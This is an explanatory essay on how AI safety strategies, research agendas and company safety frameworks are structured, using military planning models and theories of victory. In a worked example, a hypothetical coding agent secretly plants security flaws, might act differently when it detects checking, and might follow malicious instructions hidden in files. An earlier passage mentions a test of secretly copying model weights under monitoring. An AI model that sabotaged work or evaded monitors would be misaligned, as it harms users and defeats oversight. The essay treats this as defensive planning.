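# Frameworks for structuring AI safety strategies and research agendas

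## What AI safety strategies and research agendas contain

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI, models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the dangers into three groups. First, people can misuse AI systems, for example to run scams, break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. Second, the systems can malfunction. The gravest case would be a loss of control, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Third, wide adoption can harm society by displacing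 workers or eroding people's ability to form their own judgements. Researchers have documented some of these harms, including fraud, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

AI safety strategies and research agendas often use the term alignment, but they define it differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They leave open whose intentions count: the developer's, the user's or those of society as a whole. *The Checklist*, an essay by Sam Bowman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defines alignment more narrowly as developers' ability to confidently steer the behaviour of the systems they deploy. The difference matters for planning because a company could meet Bowman's definition with a system that does what the company wants but what much of the public does not.

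An evaluation systematically assesses what a model can do, how vulnerable it is or what effects it may have, before or after release. One example tests whether a model can secretly copy out another model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) while completing a legitimate task under monitoring by a second AI system. Interpretability is how well humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output.

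### Four kinds of document

People who work on AI safety write many plans, and they use the terms "strategy" and "research agenda" loosely. BlueDot Impact (2025), which runs AI safety courses, drew up a list of routes to success after the list's author had read more than 50 such plans. The list includes treaty proposals, a company researcher's essay and a government institute's research agenda. It helps to sort these documents by the question each is meant to answer.

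A strategy is an account of how an actor will reach a goal. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, says that developing one involves identifying the actors someone might influence, listing the actions open to each, judging which actions would help and what would motivate the actor to take or avoid them, and then finding a way to bring about better choices. Individuals, campaigners and governments have all written strategies. Bowman's, as BlueDot Impact summarises it, is to align an AI system of roughly human ability and then use it to align more powerful ones. *A Narrow Path*, written by campaigners, proposes a 20-year global pause on superintelligent AI, enforced by new international bodies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives a mission and justifies it on the grounds that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security,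 since these require access to very sensitive knowledge.

A strategy's most important readers are the few people able to carry it out, such as company executives, ministers and large funders. They face major decisions, including whether a company should try to stay at the front of the field or hold back, how much of its compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) should go to safety research, and whether a state should seek a treaty.

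A research agenda lists the problems a group thinks researchers should work on, usually with reasons. One example is *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It covers six areas of risk, including cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. A typical entry states the problem, describes the methods AISI already uses and gives a sample of what it hopes to do next. On criminal misuse, for instance, AISI describes putting a large set of questions about committing crimes to various models and having another model grade how far each one complied. It acknowledges that this test covers only text and only single exchanges. AISI withholds its work on dual-use science, where the same knowledge can serve both beneficial research and misuse.

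AISI wrote this agenda partly for outsiders. It wants to draw other research bodies to these problems, encourage funding and find collaborators, and the agenda also lists AISI's own hiring priorities. An agenda could therefore affect who is hired, what is funded and what a mathematician or economist with no background in AI safety works on next. For its Alignment Project, AISI arranged the open questions by academic discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own field. In one job advert, AISI invites applications from people whose ideas do not fit any workstream in its current agenda and offers to contact them if a suitable role arises, so its ordinary vacancies presumably follow the agenda.

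A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on what it must do when one of its models becomes dangerous. In it, the company commits to specific responses if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the company will tighten security around the model's weights, restrict access and monitor use. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

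The research organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include protections for deployed models, nine include capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Their first readers are each company's own testers, security staff and executives, because the policies guide decisions about whether to release a model, how heavily to guard it and, in the extreme case, whether to keep building it. Regulators and competitors read them too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat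 similar standards within months.

A roadmap is a set of goals with dates. Companies write roadmaps to coordinate their departments and to show outsiders what they plan to do. Anthropic, for example, addresses its Frontier Safety Roadmap to its staff, other developers, policymakers and customers. The decisions are mostly about what to do first and how much effort to give it, such as which security project to staff this year and which to postpone.

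These categories overlap. Since version 3, Anthropic's framework has required the company to publish a roadmap. BlueDot Impact classes AISI's research agenda as a strategy, which is fair because AISI explains how its findings should have an effect through informed governments, international standards, and direct technical work with AI companies. But a group can write an excellent list of problems without saying how solving them would make anyone safer, and a reader who mistakes an agenda for a strategy may not notice the omission.

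### Why planning is hard here

AI developers have no equivalent of the maximum failure rate that engineers in mature industries can often plan a safety programme around. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. One reason is that training objectives may only partly match what developers want. For example, a developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text but want a helpful and accurate product. Interpretability methods might reveal the mismatch, but they still rest on major simplifying assumptions.

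Good results in an evaluation may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A company that planned to release any model that passed the benchmarks would have released both kinds.

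Even less is known about what will work further into the future. AISI's alignment team wrote in 2025 that no known technical mitigation is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the team is right, any plan that extends past AGI includes at least one step that nobody knew how to carry out in 2025.

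The systems that a safety plan covers also keep changing. The best ones improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years to draft and put into effect. Some governments imposed duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which was a reasonable proxy for capability when most gains came from bigger training runs. The proxy became less reliable when developers found that they could also improve results by letting a model use more compute while it answers. According to AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, protective measures are also quickly falling further behind capabilities.

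Authors revise their strategies and agendas over time. AISI presents its agenda as a "snapshot in time". METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Frequent revision could mean that a company is learning quickly or that it is loosening rules as they begin to constrain it, and readers can tell which only by examining the changes.

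AI companies often write the frameworks that would constrain them. These companies compete, and one that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. They also know things about their models that outsiders do not, including what went wrong during development, so they are often best placed to make a framework look adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe enough, but "They decide what is a good argument."

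Public bodies also have their own interests, though milder ones. One of AISI's criteria for choosing research areas is whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution. The criterion is sensible, but AISI is such an organisation and could be expected to favour it. Interests like these make a plan's text weak evidence of how the organisation reached its decisions, though they don't make the plan wrong.

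### Disciplining judgement and presenting it

The central question about all four kinds of document is whether they change what anyone does. Stein-Perlman offers a useful standard, that a plan is good insofar as trying to implement it can be expected to improve important decisions. Before asking about improvement, though, one has to ask about difference. A framework *disciplines* judgement if its use leads people to different decisions from those they would otherwise have taken. It only *presents* judgement if they would have taken the same decisions without it. ("Framework" here covers any planning structure, from a three-part model of strategy to a company's safety policy.)

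Suppose a company tests a new model and cannot rule out that it would help a novice build a biological weapon. The company's policy calls for stronger protections, so it delays the release by a month to install them. If the executives would have released the model on schedule without the policy, the policy changed their decision. If they had already decided on the delay, perhaps because the security team insisted or because they feared a scandal, the policy only gave them a respectable way to explain it. An outsider could not tell these two cases apart. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, but that alone does not show whether the developers' policies changed their decisions.

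Checking whether a company followed its framework does not establish whether the framework changed its behaviour. Outside assessments of compliance are still scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. Even a company that complied fully may have written rules that required only what it already planned to do. A company might also break an ambitious rule yet act more cautiously than it would have without one. Better evidence would be a record of what people intended before they consulted the framework, or a comparison with similar groups that had none. A case in which a company followed its framework at a clear sacrifice would also be some evidence.

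An agenda may affect some readers more than others. AISI's agenda might not change the work of AISI's own teams, because they wrote down what they were already doing, but it might still redirect a university researcher who had never thought about the subject. Publishing a plan is also useful because critics cannot find its flaws until they can read it. However, a rigid structure does not guarantee good decisions, and it can lead people to worse ones than they would have made using their own judgement.

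Those who do want a structure disagree about where planning should begin. In the ends, ways and means model, which comes from military planning, planners ask what they want to achieve, how, and with what resources. Backward planning starts from the final goal and works out what must be true or done before it. That goal is sometimes set out in a theory of victory, which describes a safe end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. Forward planning starts from present tools, models and results and looks for the most useful next step. A looser approach, which BlueDot Impact calls muddling through, is to pursue many risk-reducing measures at once without committing to a single theory of victory, in the hope that together they leave enough margin of safety or that a clearer strategy emerges. BlueDot Impact leans towards a mixture, in which different groups back different strategies according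 to what each group does best.

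## Planning by ends, ways and means

Arthur Lykke, a colonel who taught at the US Army War College, developed the model of ends (goals), ways (courses of action) and means (resources) for his students. It first appeared in print in a 1982 course text, and US military planning manuals have since included it. *Causal Theories of Threat and Success* (Jakobsen, 2022) describes an expanded version, which adds assumptions and risk, as the basis of Western strategic thinking in general.

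### The three-legged stool

Lykke came to the War College in 1976, and his department head soon told him to rethink how it taught strategy. He spent about a year reading the classics on strategy and listening to visiting generals and admirals. In *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020), an interview from near the end of his life, he recalled admirals saying that the country needed a maritime strategy and that this meant 600 ships. A few weeks later, a Marine general said that there was also an amphibious strategy, which needed ships too. This bothered Lykke, who decided that the speakers did not agree on what a strategy was.

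Lykke said his answer came to him in a dream. He saw an eagle labelled "national security" sitting on a three-legged stool labelled "military strategy". The legs were objectives, concepts and resources, which he later renamed ends, ways and means. In a second picture, someone had sawn off part of the resources leg, and the eagle was in danger of falling.

Lykke's 1989 article "Defining Military Strategy" also expresses strategy as the sum of ends, ways and means. Webb's *Rethinking Strategy* (2019), an army major's master's thesis on the history of the model, describes the examples Lykke showed the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 1987. His ends included deterring war and defending American territory. His ways, which he also called strategic concepts, included forward defence (stationing troops close to where an enemy would attack) and keeping strategic reserves. His means were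 forces, manpower, materiel and money.

An article from the Australian Army Research Centre quotes Lykke's rule that the three legs of the stool "must not only exist, they must be balanced", and explains that the angle of tilt represents risk. If the stool tilts, a planner can scale down the ends, find other ways, add means, or accept the risk. The article notes that Lykke gave planners no clear guidance beyond this. The tilt illustrates risk but doesn't give its probability.

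Balance was Lykke's own test of a strategy. *Evaluating Strategies* (Miller, 2020) describes three more that the US Defense Department uses. A strategy is suitable if its ways are adequate to reach the end, feasible if the existing means are enough to carry it out, and acceptable if its benefits outweigh its costs and the law permits it.

Other strategy teachers did not accept the model at first. Two army journals rejected Lykke's article around 1981. Speakers from three other military colleges testified after him at the Senate hearing, and all disagreed with him. Robert Wood of the Naval War College doubted that leaders usually set clear ends, and said that strategists should prepare a range of options for changing situations. Dennis Drew, an air force colonel, said that Lykke had left out the nature of the conflict. Greg Foster of the National Defense University objected to planning military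 strategy separately from a nation's other instruments of power. According to Webb, nobody on the thirteen later panels built on the model.

Lykke's model spread anyway, which Webb attributes mostly to Lykke's role as an editor and the US Army's situation at the time, rather than to the model's merits. Lykke edited the college's strategy textbook. His 1982 edition opened with four articles that contradicted parts of his model, but by 1989 he had dropped them and put his own work first. In the 1980s the Army was preparing to fight a known enemy, the Soviet Union, in a known place. Its budget was growing, new doctrine set out how to fight, and the defence secretary had said that troops should go to war only with clear objectives and enough forces to win. Officers could therefore specify ends, ways and means without much trouble, which AI safety researchers can rarely do.

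### What the questions catch

Lykke's examples show two kinds of bad plan he hoped to prevent. One has resources and activity but no stated goal. He complained that the defence secretary's 1980 "posture statement" to Congress was all about manpower and weapons and ignored what the forces were meant to accomplish. The other has a goal without the resources to reach it. In January 1980 President Carter declared that the United States would repel any outside force that tried to take control of the Persian Gulf. Lykke took this as a clear end and used his model to show how hard it would be to devise a strategy for it.

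Both mistakes are easy to make in AI safety. A company can promise to detect deceptive models before hiring anyone to do the work. A research group can keep running a type of experiment because it is good at it, without being able to say how the results would change what anyone does. Asking what the ends, ways and means are takes an afternoon at most and will often reveal either problem.

The model's defenders treat it as a set of questions like these. Elkus (2014), in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, criticizes how militaries use the model but notes that Lykke meant the elements as questions to ask, not as variables in a formula. Webb observes that a sum still has a value when one of its terms is missing, whereas a strategy with no means is useless. This is a fair criticism of the equation but not of the questions, and if anything it is a reason to ask all three.

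Jacqueline Whitt, a War College professor, argues for separating ends, ways and means in the college's online journal, War Room. She argues that strategists who don't may mistake means for ends, or list desirable outcomes and resources without connecting them. She thinks recent US National Security Strategies make the second mistake. They include plenty about what the country wants and something about the instruments it has, but very little about how the instruments would produce the outcomes.

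### An invented example: detecting sabotage

Lykke, his defenders and his critics all write about war, so using the model in AI safety means extending their arguments. For example, suppose a company has deployed a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software for customers. Its safety team worries that the agent might sabotage some of this work, for instance by adding a security flaw that looks accidental. The team has 12 researchers and wants to be able to detect sabotage within 18 months.

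By month 18, the team wants to catch at least nine in ten acts of sabotage planted by its own members, while wrongly flagging no more than one in a thousand ordinary pieces of work. "Detect sabotage" would be too vague an end, because the team couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

It has two possible ways of doing this. One is a monitor, a second AI model that reads everything the agent does and flags whatever looks suspicious. The other is a probe, a small statistical tool that checks the agent's internal calculations for patterns that tend to accompany deception. The means are 12 people for 18 months (216 researcher-months), some computing power, and access to the agent's internals.

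The team then works out how many people the plan needs. The monitor needs six, the probe needs five, and planting the sabotage to test both methods needs four. That makes 15 people, or 270 researcher-months, and the team is three people short. Lykke's stool tilts because the means are too small for the ends and ways. The team could ask for three more researchers, give up the probe, aim for less or go ahead without enough people. It decides to aim for less and look only for security flaws in code, leaving out subtler sabotage such as the agent deliberately doing poor work on research tasks. With this narrower end, the monitor needs five people, planting the sabotage needs two and the probe still needs five, which brings the total to 12.

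Under the Defense Department's three tests, the plan looks feasible now that the numbers add up. Its acceptability depends partly on the customers, who may not want a second system reading their code. Its suitability depends on whether a monitor and a probe are enough to catch sabotage. The team thinks they are but can't be sure.

The exercise was still worth doing, because without it the team might have discovered only in month 15 that it had nobody to build the tests. The executives who approve the plan can also see what it leaves out, and can object if research sabotage worries them most. The plan's ends, ways and means are now in balance, but nobody has yet given a reason to believe that either method will work.

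### The missing explanation

This gap is the main criticism of the model. In *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, Meiser calls the model a crutch that leads people to treat strategy as a problem of "ends-means congruence". Planners who think this way check whether they have enough troops for the job, but may never ask why sending them would get it done. The sabotage team did much the same when it spent its effort on getting from 15 people down to 12.

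Balance among ends, ways and means does not determine whether a plan succeeds. Webb notes that Lykke never explained how balancing the three would secure the objective, so a planner could balance them perfectly and still lose. Elkus adds that a strategist can balance them terribly and still win because the opponent does even worse. Balance is therefore at most a requirement for a plan to be practicable, which is also Miller's view.

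M. L. Cavanaugh, a US Army strategist, sharply criticised the model for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He objects that strategy cannot be reduced to an equation, that the "ends" of a war rarely end anything, that the formula covers only one's own ends, ways and means and ignores the enemy, and that American strategy has done poorly since the military adopted it. The objection about the enemy matters most for the sabotage team. Iain King, a former British defence official also writing for the institute, explains that ignoring the enemy is dangerous because a planner has to make some assumptions about an adversary, who will then try to defy them.

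An AI model that sabotages its users' work is an unusual adversary because its developers can inspect it, run it thousands of times and retrain it. However, it might still behave differently when its input suggests that someone is checking. A monitor that performed well in tests the model could recognize could then miss sabotage in ordinary use, and the team's table of people and months would not show this problem.

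The opponent also changes over time, so the plan has to change too. The company will probably update or replace the coding agent within 18 months, perhaps several times. Wood and his fellow panellists described a similar problem in 1987, when they told the senators that objectives change during a war. If the end and means are fixed, nothing in the plan prompts the team to check whether anyone still uses the system they are studying.

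Webb's most serious criticism is of Lykke's belief that the military could work out its strategy separately from the nation's political and economic strategy. Lykke's model does not require this separation, but it is an easy mistake to make when using the model, because people tend to list the ways and means they control. The sabotage team listed its own researchers but not the engineers who run the coding agent or the staff who would have to read the alerts, even though a detector is useless if those people switch it off.

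Cavanaugh's claim about America's record is much weaker. He and Webb both connect the model with disappointing wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere, and Webb says that it "contributed significantly" to them. Cavanaugh admits that correlation is not causation. Webb openly assumes that officers solve problems by following published doctrine, though he concedes that they also draw on intuition and experience. If they rely mostly on those, a bad formula in a manual might not have made much difference. Whitt lists other possible causes, including domestic politics and relations between civilian leaders and the military. None of the three compares officers who used the model with officers who didn't, so the wars are weak evidence about its effects.

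### Adding a theory of success

One remedy is to make planners write down the missing explanation as a theory of success, a causal account of why the chosen actions should produce the desired result. Some military writers call this a theory of victory, but that term means something broader in AI governance. Jakobsen asks planners to complete the sentence "if we do X, then Y will happen, because of Z". They must also state their assumptions, check that the argument is logically consistent, and look for evidence that Z is true, including from similar past cases.

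Jakobsen applies this to NATO's decision to send about 5,000 troops to the Baltic states and Poland after Russia used force in Ukraine in 2014. The force was far too small to stop an invasion. It was a tripwire, meant to deter Russia because attacking it would bring a punishing response from the rest of the alliance. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated that Russia could overrun the Baltic states in less than 60 hours, and that stopping a large surprise attack at the border would take seven brigades, or about 35,000 people.

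Both plans have the same end, and a planner could balance either one. They differ in why they are expected to work. The tripwire works if Russia's leaders weigh costs and benefits roughly as NATO expects. The larger force is supposed to work because it could hold the border. To choose between the plans, NATO has to decide how far it trusts each explanation, and the ends, ways and means model cannot help with that decision.

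The same sentence works for the opponent's behaviour, and Jakobsen calls the result a theory of threat. He considers one theory that Russia will expand wherever it would lose little by doing so, which implies a high risk of attack, and another that Russia mainly wants to stop NATO from expanding, which implies a low risk. The sabotage team could disagree in a similar way. Some members might think the agent would sabotage code only where nobody seemed to be checking, while others might think it would do so only when an outsider had hidden malicious instructions in the files it was reading. The team needs tests that look exactly like ordinary work if the first group is right, and should be checking the files for hidden instructions if the second is.

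The team's theory of success might be that a monitor built using planted sabotage and run on all the agent's work will catch real sabotage, because real and planted sabotage leave similar traces. Writing this down makes it easy to see that the plan depends on the traces being similar. The team could test that assumption, at least partly, by having two members plant sabotage with techniques the monitor's builders have never seen and checking whether the monitor catches it. The balanced plan might have left that experiment until month 17, but the written theory gives the researchers a strong reason to run it in month two.

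Richard Rumelt, a business strategist, offers a different remedy in *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011). He says that a good strategy has a diagnosis, a guiding policy and coherent action. Planning starts with a diagnosis of what the challenge is and which part of it is critical, rather than with a goal, as Lykke taught. The guiding policy is an overall approach to the challenge. Coherent actions are steps that carry out the policy and support one another.

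For the sabotage team, the diagnosis could be that it has no confirmed cases of real sabotage, so it can't tell a good detector from a bad one. Its guiding policy would then be to trust a detector only once it has caught sabotage that its builders did not know about. The team might assign four people to plant sabotage and keep their techniques secret from the others, six to build the two detectors, and two to work with the staff who review the alerts. It still has 12 people, but it now has a reason for the split, and it has doubled the number who plant sabotage because it lacks confirmed cases to test detectors on.

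Neither remedy guarantees a good plan. A team can fill in Rumelt's three elements as a formality, and a wrong diagnosis might misdirect all 12 people. A team can also choose its plan first and invent a theory of success afterwards to justify it. The theory can discipline the team's judgement only if it is specific enough to turn out false. Jakobsen himself expects politics, bias and clever enemies to defeat some well-argued strategies, and he advises planners to hedge by considering more than one theory.

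### Putting numbers on the links

The team can separately estimate how likely each claim in the monitor's theory of success is to be true. Suppose it breaks the theory into four steps. The numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier ones have*.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The team plants sabotage that is realistic enough to learn from | 0.8 | 0.80 |
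| The monitor also catches kinds of sabotage that the team did not plant | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| The monitor keeps working after the company updates the agent | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Staff who review the alerts recognise real sabotage and act on it | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of succeeding, but the monitor has only about a 17% chance of working as intended (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168). A team that had checked only its staffing might have been much more confident.

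The numbers also suggest where to put people. If the team could make the first step certain, the total would rise from 0.17 to 0.21. Raising the last step from 0.5 to 0.7 would do more, taking the total to about 0.24. But the balanced plan had no one working on the last step, because reading alerts is another department's job. (This is Webb's complaint about planning in isolation again, now with a price attached.)

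Suppose that the probe has a 0.2 chance of working, independent of whether the monitor works. The team then fails only if both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.832 × 0.8, or about 0.67. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 0.33, nearly twice the chance with the monitor alone. On these figures, giving up the probe to balance ends, ways and means, which seemed reasonable earlier, would have nearly halved the team's chance of success, unless the researchers it freed could have greatly improved the monitor.

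The two methods probably aren't independent, because the team is testing both on the same planted sabotage and the same staff will read the alerts from both. If the planted cases are unrealistic or the staff ignore alerts, both methods fail together. Suppose the probe works 20% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the monitor has failed. The total is then 0.168 + 0.832 × 0.1, or about 0.25. In the worst case, the probe works whenever the monitor does, so the monitor adds nothing and the total is the probe's own 0.2.

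The team could therefore have different people plant the sabotage for each method, or send the probe's alerts to a different group of reviewers. Under Lykke's model, either change would count as using extra resources for no benefit, since the team would seem to be doing the same work twice.

The figure of 0.33 and the other estimates are rough, because nobody has a track record of catching sabotage by AI models from which to estimate such chances. Splitting a plan into enough steps can also make almost any plan look hopeless, especially if the planner forgets to assume at each step that the previous ones succeeded, or overlooks other routes to the same result. The estimates are more useful for comparing options, such as assigning two people to the monitor or to the reviewers, than for predicting whether the project will succeed.

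### What carries over to research

Whitt grants the critics that the model leaves out the adversary, the environment and adaptation, and that a strategy without them will be deficient, but she argues that planners can still add them. She also notes that the definitions critics prefer still contain ends, ways and means. For example, the political scientist Barry Posen calls grand strategy a state's theory about how to produce security for itself. Security is the end, producing it requires ways, and a state can't say how to produce it without considering its resources, which are the means. Whitt adds that the War College no longer assigns Lykke's article, and that it teaches the model as a starting point that students are free to criticise.

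Whitt is right that a strategy needs all three elements, and the critics don't really deny it. Cavanaugh would keep the model as a check on whether the means are enough for the ends. The remaining dispute is over whether planners who start with the model go on to think about causes and opponents, or stop once the three elements balance. Both sides rely on experience and anecdote. Given this uncertainty, it seems safer to write the theory of success first and then use the model to check that the team has the means to carry it out. This order adds no work, and it makes it harder to mistake a balance between ends, ways and means for a reason to expect success.

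Of the model's three parts, means transfer most easily to AI safety, because research groups have headcounts, computing budgets and deadlines just as armies do. King thinks the model works best for dividing resources among competing demands. Ends also transfer, as long as the group can say what it would observe if it reached them.

Balance carries over less well to research. King complains that planners who use the formula tend to assume diminishing returns, where each extra unit adds less than the last and "just enough" will do. But in war, one more unit can turn a defeat into a victory. The same can happen in research. Three people might get nowhere on a probe that five could have finished, and then splitting a shortage evenly between two methods would be the worst choice.

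The ways are the hardest part. A general who chooses forward defence has troops who already know how to do it, because the army has written it into doctrine and practised it, but a safety researcher who lists "interpretability" under ways may be naming a hope more than a method. For goals that lie past AGI, AISI's alignment team knew of no reliable mitigation, so the ways are missing, and more money will not necessarily supply them. For example, doubling the sabotage team to 24 people won't help it detect deception from the agent's internal calculations if they contain no readable sign of it.

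Elkus, drawing on the military scholar Christopher Paparone, suggests that reasoning back from an end works well when the problem is tractable, such as calculating the most efficient way to move forces. When the problem is poorly understood and cause and effect are hard to trace, planners do better to keep questioning how they have framed it and to settle for solutions that are good enough. Staffing the sabotage project is a tractable problem, but finding out whether a probe can detect deception at all is, for now, closer to the poorly understood kind.

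For harder problems, King suggests borrowing a method from international development called problem-driven iterative adaptation. People pick a problem, try several responses at once, feed the results quickly into the next round and expand whatever works. He thinks the Allied armies of the First World War effectively did this when they learned to combine different types of forces, though it took four years and millions of lives. The sabotage team could also work this way. For its first four months, it might aim only to find out whether either method catches sabotage that the method's builders have never seen. The ends, ways and means model suits a short goal like that quite well, because the team already has the people and knows how to run the experiment.

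But this approach relies on feedback, and sabotage provides very little. An army that uses bad tactics soon finds out, but if the monitor raises no alerts for a year, the team won't know whether the agent has behaved well or the monitor has missed its sabotage. The team can get feedback on demand only by planting sabotage, and the results are informative only to the extent that the planted cases resemble real ones.

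## Working backward from a final goal

The sabotage team could test its monitor on an existing agent. Researchers who worry about much more capable systems have nothing to test yet, and their first real feedback might come from an irreversible failure. They could instead plan backward from the safe outcome they want and research whatever is missing.

The best argument for doing so is that safety probably depends on several things going right together. Suppose it takes four, with independent chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. As with the steps of the sabotage monitor, the chances multiply, giving a total of about 0.07. Raising one of the 0.9 chances by 0.05 adds about 0.004 to the total, while raising the 0.1 chance by the same amount adds about 0.036, nine times as much. The gain from a given increase in one chance is proportional to the product of the others, so it is always largest for the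 lowest chance.

A group that plans forward from what it does well may miss this, because it knows mainly about its own link. UK AISI's alignment team thinks the field already has this problem. It says researchers struggle to see how different areas depend on one another, so they choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on and neglect others that matter to the whole. The weak link may be weak because it is hard to improve, in which case an improvement of 0.05 takes far more effort there than elsewhere. But nobody can make that comparison without knowing where the weak links are.

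### A theory of victory

The research group Convergence Analysis argues that AI governance should work toward existential security, a state in which AI poses negligible existential risk, meaning risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This state must last either indefinitely or long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. The group calls such a state an endgame. A theory of victory describes an endgame and gives a strategy for reaching it.

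The group thinks that one outcome to aim for is easier to plan around than a list of disasters to avoid. Chess beginners, for example, often learn a standard arrangement of their pieces instead of memorising every opening trap. A shared goal might also stop people from working against each other, since a measure that reduces one danger can worsen another.

The theory's endgame must be secure and leave people free to change course, because a safe but miserable world could otherwise become permanent. Its strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. People must also be able to act on the strategy, which rules out hoping for a technical barrier that halts progress.

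One objection is that people manage most risks continually without ever making them negligible. Convergence Analysis replies that any non-negligible existential risk makes a catastrophe almost certain, given enough time. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 90%, but the chance of getting through 1,000 years is only about 37%. However, catastrophe need not be almost certain if the risk keeps shrinking. If the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total over all time would stay below 2%, so a world that kept getting safer might do well without ever reaching a fixed end state. The group's own standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, also allows more risk than it may seem to. At a constant risk, an expected 500 years means about an 18% chance of failure in the first century.

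A theory of victory must also hold up across all plausible scenarios. These differ in when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) arrives, how suddenly capabilities jump, and how hard the technical safety problems turn out to be. A strategy that works only if progress is slow would fail this test. The group expects a robust theory to be a set of conditional plans, with an endgame and strategy for each scenario. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also organised a research agenda around scenarios.) Conditional plans make the requirement easier to meet, but planners then have to recognise which scenario they are in early enough to act. Until one theory is clearly best, the group suggests favouring measures that would help several, such as raising public awareness and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance.

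Convergence Analysis describes three candidate theories of victory without choosing between them. Under a moratorium, countries agree not to develop AI past some threshold and enforce this by controlling access to computing power. Under an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces security for everyone, and a mistake in its design might be impossible to reverse. Under defensive acceleration, governments and developers advance protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, although it is often hard to tell in advance which is which. These strategies would presumably need different research. A moratorium requires ways to detect secret training runs, while a leviathan requires a solution to the control problem before anyone builds it. A funder who accepts that the field needs a theory of victory therefore still has to choose one before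 knowing what to fund.

The group's main historical comparison is with nuclear weapons. Einstein argued for world government after the Second World War, and so, for a time, did Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to coordinate before an arms race began, but failed after a bad meeting with Churchill. Bertrand Russell's endgame was also international control of the bomb, but he proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Einstein rejected preventive war because even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins.

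None of these plans came about. Nuclear powers deter one another with the threat of mutual destruction, which Convergence Analysis does not count as existential security because it works only as long as their leaders behave rationally. In some ways AI looks like an even harder problem. Its many peaceful uses are good reasons to build it even without a rival, and thieves can copy a trained model but not a warhead. But AI can also strengthen defences, and a developer who fears losing control of a system has a selfish reason not to build it.

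This history provides little support for backward planning. Famous scientists described clear endgames soon after the danger appeared, but they didn't achieve them. Defenders could say that the plans failed because their strategies were implausible, which is why a theory of victory also needs a strategy. This is reasonable, but it means that the difficult part is the strategy, which naming an endgame doesn't provide.

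### One plan for the whole field

Some people would go further and have everyone in AI safety work from one comprehensive, public plan. They start by arguing that almost no project would make AI safe by itself, even if it succeeded completely. A perfect method for controlling AI systems wouldn't protect anyone from a developer who doesn't use it. A better way of training AI systems might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to adopt, and somebody would have to make companies pay. An agreement between the United States and China would need enforcement, and it wouldn't bind anyone else.

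Each group may assume that another will handle the next step. Technical researchers leave adoption to governance specialists, who may be busy with chip exports or bioterrorism. The field could lack an essential part even if every group coordinated well with its neighbours. A single plan would make the gap visible, show where people are duplicating work, and help newcomers find something useful to do. Even a bad plan could help, because once everyone can see that a step has no known solution, researchers and funders have a reason to work on that step or propose a better plan.

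BlueDot Impact tried to make a plan in the winter of 2024 to 2025 and published notes on how it went. Before starting, it rated several methods. It expected that defining existential security and working backward from there would produce a sufficient plan, but gave this method a low score for tractability. It gave a high tractability score to starting from a list of risks.

That method soon became unmanageable. The planners wrote scenarios for each risk, broke each scenario into steps and looked for a measure that would block each step. According to BlueDot Impact, about five major risks produced about 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of measures. Many measures conflicted with each other. For example, restricting the release of model weights conflicted with giving more people access to AI. The process also favoured small fixes over larger changes that could prevent many harms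 at once.

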